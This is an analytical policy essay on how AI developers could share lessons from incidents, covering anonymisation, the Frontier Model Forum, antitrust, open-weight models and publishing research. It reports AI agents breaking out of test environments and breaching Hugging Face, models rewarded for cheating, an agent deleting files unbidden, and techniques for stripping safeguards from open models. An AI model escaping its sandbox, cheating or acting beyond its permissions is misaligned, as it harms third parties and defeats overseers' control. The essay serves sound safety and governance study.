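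The study does show that securities filings are a poor place to learn from AI failures, since only 84 of the 278 general passages matched both the technology and the harm in the incident. Companies are also writing more of this general language. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. These companies often gave no details of what they were doing about the risk.

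Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the SEC define which AI incidents matter to investors, drawing on its 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. Their examples include systematic model failures and errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers. Such a rule would help investors, but it would leave out near misses and most failures in testing, which cost shareholders nothing. It also would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic when their models broke out in July, because both companies were private. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October.

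### Hiding one company among five

De-identification works well in aviation partly because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so a member that reads an unsigned report from another can already narrow the source to five companies.

Suppose the report describes an agent that escaped during a hacking test in August. If only three of the five companies run such tests, and two of those had none under way that month, readers can work out which company it was even though the report names nobody. Readers can often get such facts from public sources, because companies announce when they pause tests, as Anthropic did in July.

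The general problem can be put in numbers. Assume that any one detail, such as the type of test or the month, has a one in four chance of fitting each company that did not send the report, and that the details are independent. If the report contains *k* details, the chance that none of the four other companies fits all of them is

(1 − (1/4)^*k*)^4.

The table compares this with the number of pilots who would fit equally common details, assuming there are 300,000 pilots.

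| Details in the report | Chance that only one of five companies fits | Pilots who fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 300,000 |
| One | 32% | About 75,000 |
| Two | 77% | About 19,000 |
| Three | 94% | About 4,700 |

Readers can probably identify the company from two details, but two details about a pilot would still leave thousands of candidates. Even if each detail fitted only one pilot in a hundred, about 30 pilots would fit both.

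The report's editor can often reduce a date to the year without losing much, but the type of test is more useful. Anthropic knew where to look in its own records because OpenAI had said that its agents escaped during a hacking test. A notice that said only "an agent left its test environment" would have protected OpenAI better but helped Anthropic less.

The editor could also wait until two companies report the same fault and describe both cases together, but a third company might make the same mistake in the meantime. Including smaller developers and testing firms would add to the possible sources of a report, but this might hide the source less than it seems, because a few companies could still account for most reports. In the study of securities filings, four of the 21 companies accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents, and Alphabet alone accounted for 28 per cent.

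A frontier developer should therefore expect its rivals to work out which reports are its own. Removing names may still keep a story out of the newspapers for a while, but the developer would need other protection against rivals, such as limits on how they may use what they learn.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has limits of that kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the forum in 2023, and its members now also include Amazon and Meta. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all members signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025. It covers attempts to get into a model without permission, dangerous capabilities such as acting autonomously, and flaws in models such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

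A member may use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing its own model for a flaw found in a rival's model or preparing for a similar incident. The agreement restricts who reads a report and how they use it, so the sender can include details that it would have to cut from a public version.

Little is known about how members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It says the forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and hacking. In May the forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited them with "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any of the improvements or say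 how many reports members had sent. The full agreement is not public, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

The forum's best-documented use is against copying. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were using the forum to detect attempts to train imitation models on their models' answers. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. The companies regard copying as a security risk because an imitation may lack the original's safeguards, but imitations also take their customers. All three gain from exchanging this information and none has to admit a mistake, so the exchange is weak evidence of whether they would share their failures.

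The Hugging Face breach is a better test. OpenAI's staff had noticed escapes weeks earlier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to the forum, but Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public announcement. Either OpenAI had sent no earlier warning through the forum, or the warning had no visible effect. The agreement may not be at fault, since OpenAI's leaders had not understood what the agents were doing and could hardly have warned others.

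The forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting does. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme triggers a legal duty to report. That concern is fair, but if a voluntary channel publishes no figures, outsiders can't check whether companies are sharing near misses.

The forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. Companies outside the forum have other restricted channels. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site that MITRE, an American non-profit, launched in April 2025 to collect confidential reports from companies. Its examples are tampering with models and other malicious acts, so it too seems to have been designed mainly for attacks by people, not for agents that break out on their own.

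### Delay, totals and outside investigators

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker privately, wait for a repair, and then publish. This is called coordinated disclosure, and in July 2026 the NSA listed new joint guidance on how to organise it. It works well for software because the repair gives the wait a natural end. A model's tendency to cheat or ignore limits may have no repair date, so a promise to publish after the repair could mean never publishing. OpenAI's September framework avoids this by letting staff publish before they have fixed the behaviour.

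Aggregate statistics, such as Anthropic's count of real break-ins among its test runs, show how common a problem is without describing any single case. Totals sorted by cause would help other developers more. If whoever collects the reports announced that nine of the year's 14 escapes had gone through a shared software store, every developer would know to check its own.

But a total can reveal a company's own count when few companies contribute to it. If the nine escapes came from only two companies, each could subtract its own cases and learn the other's number. The collector could withhold any total that comes from fewer than three companies, but in a group of six, some causes might never reach that threshold.

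An outside investigator can read the full record and publish the findings, as METR and Redwood did for one week of the Hugging Face breach. Readers get an independent account, and the company keeps its transcripts and training methods private. How much readers can trust the account depends on who chose the events to examine and what the company could remove. A company may reasonably ask the investigator to remove a working password or a customer's name, but readers have much less reason to trust the findings if it can also remove a conclusion. The investigator should at least state what kind of material was removed and who asked for its removal.

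Some outside evaluators may soon be able to see failures without being invited in after each one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access to their systems, training processes and safety practices, much like employees have. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first step of his plan to slow the development of the most capable models. Embedded evaluators could learn of near misses that the company never wrote up, but they would need a clear right to publish what they found, or they would have to keep it secret too.

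### Testing the rule "reports confidential, lessons public"

NASA keeps pilots' names secret and publishes what they learned. The same rule would work for much of what went wrong at AI companies in 2026. Developers benefit from learning that they should check whether a test environment is sealed before starting, or that human reviewers wrongly dismissed an automated monitor's warnings, and attackers gain nothing from either lesson.

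The rule is harder to apply when the lesson is dangerous. Suppose a developer discovers that an odd way of phrasing a question gets its model to explain how to make a virus deadlier, and that the phrasing probably works on other companies' models. Those companies need the exact words to test their models. But if the developer published them, people who wanted to misuse the models would have them too, perhaps before anyone had fixed the problem. The developer should first tell the companies that can fix it.

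Someone has to decide which lessons are too dangerous to publish. The company that found the fault understands it best, but can claim a lesson is dangerous when it is only embarrassing. An industry body has less at stake in one member's failure, but its members may all prefer to keep quiet about a fault they share. Government officials can judge threats to national security, but may withhold too much because the public is unlikely to blame them for withholding a lesson it never knew existed. Independent reviewers avoid most of these conflicts if they have seen the full report and do not work for a rival, but few people have the expertise.

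The best arrangement is probably for the company to propose what to withhold and for independent reviewers to decide, with advice from officials on weapons and other security matters. The company would have to explain what harm somebody could do with the information. Lost customers, bad publicity and lawsuits would not count as reasons.

Each decision to withhold should also have an end date. For a software flaw, that could be the day the maker fixes it or 90 days after the maker was warned, whichever comes first. For the virus question, reviewers might extend the secrecy every six months for years, but each time they should have to find that the danger remains. The reviewers should include someone who did not make the original decision, since people tend to defend their own judgements.

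While the reviewers withhold a lesson, they could publish a short notice saying so, with the kind of system it concerns and the date of their next review. A smaller developer with that kind of system could then ask for the details in confidence. Without the notice, outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers were withholding a lesson or the failure had yielded none.

Even after a well-run review, lessons become less useful as editors make them more general. OpenAI's engineers would surely have agreed in May that agents belong in a sealed environment, and they believed they had built one. But Anthropic decided to strengthen its own test environments after reading how OpenAI's models had got out of theirs. If editors remove everything that could identify a company or help an attacker, public lessons may become as general as the warnings in annual reports.

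The rule also should not apply to people affected by a failure. The Philadelphia police needed to know which tip was false, and they could not have learned that from a general lesson about web forms.

### When rivals exchange information

Competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between rivals. They may not agree to fix prices or limit output, and regulators become suspicious when they exchange commercial plans that would help them do so. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists sharing incidents and near misses among the ways AI companies could cooperate. He argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter them, even if their fears are unfounded.

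This seems to have happened in the effort against copying. People familiar with it said the companies limited their exchanges because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed, according to Hindustan Times. The outgoing Biden administration had already withdrawn the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary. The Trump administration asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued no replacement when the commentary appeared.

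The Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce competition law, said in a 2014 statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, describes that statement as a useful model for AI companies that share vulnerabilities, incident reports or defences. Exchanges about release dates, investment or the pace of development are riskier, because companies compete on those things.

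A single sentence in an incident report can contain both a safety lesson and a company secret. From "Our agent escaped through the software store while we were testing the model we will release in March", a rival could learn about a fault and a product launch. The company can cut the launch date, since other developers don't need it to fix their own software stores. Cutting it also makes the company a little harder to identify.

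In September 2026, Amodei wanted the leading companies to coordinate on slowing down, and suggested that the government consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. This linked the fairly manageable antitrust concern about exchanging incident reports to a much more serious one, because a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from competition.

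OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, did not think an antitrust exemption was needed. He said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

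Sharing only incident reports is probably legal under antitrust law. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a planned exchange and say whether it would object. New guidance modelled on the 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information would help companies that don't ask for a review. Neither a review nor new guidance would stop a private company from suing, though a court might find the government's view persuasive.

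A sharing arrangement could still harm competition by leaving companies out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected in September that calls for stricter safety could let the leading laboratories set the rules for everyone else. A closed exchange of lessons raises a similar problem. If only six companies learn how agents get out through a shared software store, a smaller rival may not find out until its own agents do the same and harm someone else's website.

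## Whether open models make faults easier to find and fix

A small developer outside the Frontier Model Forum has no access to what members tell each other, but it can download an open-weight model and look for faults itself. Supporters of open models think developers learn from mistakes faster this way than by waiting for companies to report them. They argue that the more people examine a model, the sooner one of them will notice a fault, and that anyone can then repair it.

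### From a fault to a shared repair

Suppose an open-weight model occasionally deletes files it wasn't told to touch. A programmer and a researcher who have never met could report and fix the fault without the developer's permission. The programmer loses a folder and posts what happened. The researcher downloads the same model, gives it the same instructions and a copy of the folder, and runs it 500 times. It deletes the folder in 11 of those runs. He examines the model's internal activity just before each deletion, trains the model further on examples of correct behaviour, and repeats the test. When the deletions stop, he posts the corrected weights.

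With a closed model, the researcher could repeat the instructions through the developer's service, but he couldn't see the internal activity or release a corrected version. The developer might also retire the model before he finished. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues say that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents others from repeating earlier research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also values stable models, and notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that no provider can change or withdraw a model that somebody has already downloaded.

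The weights are not enough for every step.

| Step | Are the weights enough? | What else the researcher may need |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Often, if the user recorded the instructions and settings | For an agent, its tools, permissions and surrounding software |
| Examine the model's internal activity | Yes | Copies saved during training, to see when the behaviour appeared |
| Learn why the model acquired the fault | Usually not | Training data and code |
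| Test a repair | Yes | The developer's own tests, to check that nothing else broke |
| Share the repair | Yes, if the licence allows it | A way to reach everyone who has a copy |
| Keep the fault out of the next model | No | Training data and code, or the developer's help |

Kapoor and colleagues give two examples of research that needs the training data. Researchers have to compare a model with its data to find out whether it has exaggerated a bias or only copied it. They also need the data to check whether it included the test questions, because a high test score means little if it did. Most developers of open-weight models do not release their data. Outsiders can often show that a fault exists and reduce it, but the developer may train the next model on the same data and get the same fault.

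Outsiders have already found important faults this way, many of them in the models' safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such experiments. Some developers had tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers recovered it by training the models on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing the models' internal activity. Other researchers found that customising a model with harmless data can weaken its safeguards, which a company adapting a model for its own use would want to know.

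These faults have been much harder to fix than to find. Tse and colleagues still list durable safeguards among the unsolved technical problems of open-weight models. The researchers have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. The others work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

### What happened when software flaws became public

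Better measurements exist for software than for AI. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied how quickly vendors repaired security flaws, using records from SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of such flaws. Public disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to release a repair, and immediate disclosure brought the repair forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors also released repairs faster than closed-source vendors. A journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, appeared in 2010.

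The study's main result is about publicly disclosing flaws, so the study as a whole is not evidence for open models. Disclosure can make even a company that keeps its code secret fix a flaw sooner, because its customers and attackers then know about it. For AI, this supports publishing failures, which a closed developer can do without releasing its weights.

The comparison between open and closed software is more relevant, but it covers only how fast makers repaired flaws already found, not whether open code led people to find them sooner. Open-source makers may differ in other ways, such as the kind of software they write. Arora and colleagues also found that makers responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts with them and supplied useful analysis. So a trusted intermediary, in addition to publicity, may have helped.

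The Heartbleed flaw shows how long a fault can survive in open code. OpenSSL is a free program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A version released in March 2012 did not properly limit how much data a request could retrieve, so an attacker could read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Anyone could have read the faulty code, but it stayed in use for two years until two teams found the flaw independently. OpenSSL released a repair in April 2014, on the day the flaw became public.

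Millions of people relied on OpenSSL, but only a handful maintained it, mostly as volunteers. Anyone could inspect the code, but doing so took time and money. The same could easily happen with open models. A popular model may attract thousands of developers who build products on it but very few who look for faults, and a less popular one may attract nobody.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

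Once the two teams had found Heartbleed, a programmer could see which check was missing and add it. A model consists of billions of numbers, and none of them is an instruction to delete files. Researchers can sometimes connect a behaviour to a pattern of internal activity, but the usual repair is more training, which can change other behaviour unintentionally. Other people can't review the repair by reading it, so they have to test the corrected model, and their tests may miss problems.

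Open weights do make that testing easier to share. Fifty researchers can run the same model on different tasks and pool what they find, whereas users of a closed service are limited by its prices, filters and terms of use. This is a real advantage, though researchers find faults more by using the model and examining its internals than by reading it as programmers read code.

The analogy with software fits the rest of an AI agent better than it fits the model. In an article for Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, its chief technology officer Chris Wright argues that an agent is a complete stack of software, which includes the model, the harness that lets the model act, the sandbox that confines it and other conventional software. Programmers can read and repair everything in that stack except the model much as they would OpenSSL. Wright expects open models to repeat the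 success of Linux, the open-source operating system, but his comparison supports open harnesses and sandboxes more strongly than open weights.

The Hugging Face breach illustrates the difference. If OpenAI had released the weights in May, outsiders might have discovered that the model tended to break out of tests, but they could not have found the flaws in OpenAI's own network or learned of the decision to let the test continue after an early alert.

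### What Hugging Face used an open model for

Three organisations cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence that defenders need open models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) claims that Hugging Face could analyse the attack and repair the damage "only because of their access to open models". NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* credits an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with helping to contain the intrusion. Red Hat describes the protections as "driven by open weights models".

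Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports the narrower claim that a model run on a company's own machines can help it investigate an attack. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. AI agents using the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and helped the staff reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company during this analysis.

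Hugging Face separately reports that it closed the flaws the attacker used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It credits none of these repairs to GLM-5.2, though the model's map of the stolen credentials presumably helped staff decide which to replace. It also doesn't say which model first detected the attack, so Fortune (2026) went too far in reporting that GLM-5.2 did. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis would have taken days without AI. That delay would have been harmful during an attack, but the analysis would still have been possible.

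The organisations making these claims have something to gain from them. NVIDIA sells chips that people use to run open models, and The Next Web reported in September that NVIDIA was buying Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Red Hat's business depends on open-source software, and the Linux Foundation hosts open-source projects. Closed developers also have an interest, since restrictions on open models would remove some of their competitors. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to prefer Hugging Face's detailed account to the summaries of it. That account is also the most cautious of the four, and Hugging Face says it is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

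A commercial provider could have solved part of the problem by checking who the investigators were and lifting the filter for them. The investigators would have needed to arrange this before the attack, and the data would still have gone to the provider. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. This is sensible advice for companies that can afford the hardware. One reader asked whether other companies could manage with a much smaller model, but the disclosure does not cover this.

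The episode is good evidence that an open model can help people investigate an attack, though a closed model without the filter might have worked just as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as a tool and was not looking for faults in it, so the episode is not evidence that people find faults sooner in open models.

### Repairs that do not reach every copy

A closed developer can fix the model on its own servers, and every user gets the repair at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and ask people to install it. Websites such as Hugging Face can stop offering the old version, but people who downloaded it can keep and share their copies. Tse and colleagues add that a fault in a popular model spreads to the products other companies build from it, so many of those products may fail in the same way.

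Slow repairs can cancel out the benefit of finding a fault early. Suppose people use a model for 24 months. If it is closed, the developer finds a certain fault after 12 months and repairs it for everyone, so each user is exposed for 12 months. If it is open, outsiders find the fault after six months, but a share *u* of users never install the repair. The average exposure is then

6 + 18*u* months.

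If a fifth of users never install the repair, the average is 9.6 months, and the open model does better. If half never install it, the average is 15 months, and the closed model does better even though its developer took twice as long to find the fault. The two are equal when a third of users never install the repair. These figures are invented, but they show that finding faults sooner is not enough. A real comparison also requires measuring how many copies get repaired, which is very hard for open models.

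Supporters can reply that ordinary software has the same problem, yet open-source software is still widely used. After Heartbleed, each website's operator had to install the fix. But software has well-established systems for distributing updates, while a company that has customised a model may have to repeat its own training and testing before it can use a new version.

A better reply is to find more of the faults before release. Tse and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, and describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model in controlled conditions, then gave wider access through its own service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Before publishing the weights, it could still repair or withdraw the model for everyone. Staged release is slower than supporters of openness want, since most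 outsiders have to wait, but it lets some of them look for faults before the weights are out.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Sharing a repair works much better for faults that hurt the user than for faults that help the user hurt someone else. The researcher's repair for the deleted files works because users want a version that stops deleting their files. But if a model helps criminals write software for breaking into banks, they will keep the old version, or take the new one and train the safeguard out of it.

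Removing a safeguard takes little effort. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. One skilled person can then post the altered model for people who could not have made it. In AISI's hacking tests, safeguards hardly mattered even on unaltered open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers just asked again. The Decoder reported that another open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, helped with attacks without resistance in a joint British and American test.

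The most promising response is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had patched afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But an attacker can still give a filtered model a dangerous document and ask it to use the contents. It is also unclear which training material produces which abilities, and hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

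Closed models have weak safeguards too. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can sometimes remove them through the retraining services that closed developers sell. But the developer can suspend the customer and fix the weakness. For open models, Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should test the most dangerous version anyone could make from the weights, not only the version it intends to release. Outsiders can run the same tests after release, but by then the developer can't take the model back.

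### Failures that nobody can count

Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins in July by searching its own test records. The developer of an open-weight model could also search its own test records, but not records of how the model behaved after release, because the model runs on other people's machines and any records stay there.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, the summary of a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole chain of organisations that put a model to use. For an open model, that chain might include the original developer, a company that adapts the model, a service that hosts it, and a hospital that uses it to manage appointments. If the hospital's agent sends patients' details to a stranger, the hospital will probably notice first. The hosting service may have the agent's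 records, and the adapting company knows what it changed, but the original developer may not know about the incident until one of them reports it.

New York's RAISE Act only partly deals with this. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, objected to the 2025 bill because it expected developers to monitor what users did with their models and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The group called this infeasible for open models, and it had a point, since developers can't report what they can't see. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a compromise that Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the bill. The 72 hours would start when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. If an unrelated company had modified the model, the developer's report could explain the limits of what it knew.

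The compromise is fair to the developer, but by itself it gives the regulator a report only from the organisation that knows least. The law also requires the state to accept reports from members of the public, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so the hospital could report but would not have to. EU rules come closer to covering the chain, because a company that significantly changes a general-purpose model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. A company that makes only small changes does not, even if one of them causes the failure.

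Matias and Zhang also object to rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power, because an agent running on a smaller model can still be dangerous if it has enough freedom to act. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that open models running on local machines could power a computer worm (a program that spreads itself) that changed its strategy as it moved between devices. Matias and Zhang would look at how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has, rather than at computing power.

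They also want reporting to cost less and follow common standards. Both matter more for open models than for closed ones, because somebody has to combine partial reports from organisations that have never dealt with each other. A common form could ask for the name and version of the original model, any later changes, the tools the agent had and who holds its records. Ten hospitals that reported the same fault might then discover that they were all using versions of one model, whereas without the model's name their reports would look like unrelated accidents.

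Even a good reporting form only works if people fill it in. A company that runs an open model privately has no provider watching it, so others are less likely to expose a failure and the company risks less by staying silent. Hosting services may be the best place to start, because they know which models they are running and could be required to keep records. That would still miss models on private machines, and being able to run them there is a large part of the appeal of open weights.

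### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues think open models should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Critics of open models often list the harm somebody could do with one, without making this comparison. A model that explains something already on Wikipedia may sound alarming, but it adds little risk.

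Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

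Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged that open models added little risk of attacks on software, because attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws and defenders could use the same tools. For fake sexual images of real people, they found the added risk considerable. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a particular person, and victims had few effective defences.

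Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the test as a complete rule for deciding what to release. It does not include a comparison of the added risk with a model's benefits, or what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. It also can't be used to assess dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The answer for hacking may have changed since 2024, partly because open models have become much more capable. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. An earlier estimate was three months. The gap varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

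In AISI's separate tests of hacking, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind closed ones. The longer test is weaker evidence, because AISI had fewer tests of that kind and nobody was defending the simulated network.

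The best closed models are more capable than GLM-5.2, but a criminal who uses one to break into a company risks having the developer notice the attack and suspend the account. Nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model. GLM-5.2 therefore gives the criminal roughly the ability of a closed model from four to seven months earlier, without the supervision. It may also be cheaper. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's longer test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it resembled.

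The result depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. A developer can say that its model adds little risk compared with the best closed one. It can also say this of last month's open release, because each release is only slightly better than the one before. But if each of six releases increases the risk by 5 per cent, the total rises by 34 per cent. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative change as well as each release.

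Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. That assumption partly failed at Hugging Face, where the filters on closed models blocked the defenders. Open models are more valuable for defence if closed developers don't give trusted defenders reliable access, even though attackers can use open models too.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Network defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities appear in models that can be used without supervision. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. If open models still trailed by four to seven months, they would match these two models between August and November. AISI warned against assuming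 this. In the later joint test, Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

The gap between closed and open models also limits what outsiders can learn from the open ones. If a new kind of fault appears only in the most capable models, closed developers will probably encounter it first, and researchers who study open models may have to wait months before they can reproduce it. Until then, they need closed developers to report what went wrong.

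## Whether publishing research makes AI development safer

Besides reports of what went wrong, a developer can publish its training methods, safety results and failed experiments without releasing a model. Supporters of open research say that outsiders can then check the work and avoid repeating mistakes. Critics answer that the same papers help careless developers catch up and help criminals do harm.

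### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mostly uses "openness" to mean that developers promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He is mainly concerned with a future in which developers are close to building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and may not yet know how to control it.

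Publishing methods may speed up AI research, which would leave less time to prepare. Bostrom expects safety researchers to gain less from open publication than other researchers, because they would share most of their work anyway, so safety could fall behind. Publishing methods also narrows the leader's advantage over its competitors, because if everyone has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data.

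A developer with a small lead has less room for caution. Bostrom imagines an AI that already works but needs six more months to be made safe. If a rival is less than six months behind, the leader must either skip that work or risk losing its lead. It would face the same choice if the only known safety measure made its AI run a hundred times slower. The more rivals there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

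Openness also lets outsiders correct a developer's mistakes. Bostrom thinks developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. A model that can't do algebra will fail an algebra test, but a model that misbehaves only in rare situations may look safe for months. Safety work may therefore gain more than other work from outside criticism. Bostrom says openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else.

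### Does publishing methods cost the leader its margin?

The claim that publishing speeds up AI progress is the weakest step in the argument, as Bostrom recognises. If one developer publishes voluntarily, others can build on its work and avoid duplicating it, so progress probably speeds up. But if a law or a strong norm made every company publish, each would earn less from its discoveries and might invest less in research. Bostrom expects a modest effect on speed either way and considers the narrower margin between competing developers more important.

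The leading AI developer can finish its remaining safety work and keep its lead only if the time that work takes is shorter than the lead. Publishing methods shortens the lead, but it may also shorten the safety work, because outsiders can help with it.

A developer with an eight-month lead could complete Bostrom's six months of safety work with two months to spare. If publishing everything cut the lead to four months, outsiders would have to shorten the safety work by more than two months for the leader to finish in time. If publishing only safety research cut the lead to seven months, the leader could still finish without outside help. These leads are invented to illustrate why Bostrom treats the two kinds of publication differently.

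Actual leads appear to be short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models become able to complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models do, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months. A six-month delay would therefore erase the leading closed developer's lead over open models, and its closed rivals are probably even closer behind.

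The leading companies have these short leads even though they keep most of their methods secret. Knowledge may be spreading anyway, as staff change jobs, companies train models on the answers of rivals' models, and separate teams make the same discovery. In that case, publishing methods would shorten the lead only a little. Alternatively, secrecy might be preserving the leads, and they would be even shorter if the companies published more. It isn't possible to tell which is true from the length of the leads, because nobody has measured them both with and without secrecy.

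A developer with a narrow lead can also still pause in some cases. In 2026 OpenAI stopped training one of its models after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic suspended some of its tests, though the two compete closely. Bostrom's argument is more convincing about pauses of six months than about pauses of a few weeks.

He adds that open development could lead many developers to build on the same code, so their systems would share its flaws. Each flaw would then be more dangerous, but a published fix would also work for more systems.

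A developer could publish its research now and stop when AI becomes dangerous enough, hoping to get the benefits of openness early and avoid the harms later. Bostrom thinks this might work, since most of what a developer publishes today would have spread by then even without being published. But somebody has to recognise when to stop, and competitors have less reason to trust a promise to share the benefits of AI if the developer can withdraw it.

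### Replication, correction and dead ends

If a company publishes how it ran an experiment, others can repeat it to find out whether the result was a fluke, an error or something more general. Anthropic did a partial replication of this kind when it drew on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach for an experiment with a model it had rewarded for cheating.

Anthropic's experiment could isolate the effect of rewarding cheating, which OpenAI's account could not easily do because many things went wrong at once in the real breach. The experiment did not show that rewarding cheating caused the breach at OpenAI, which had trained different models.

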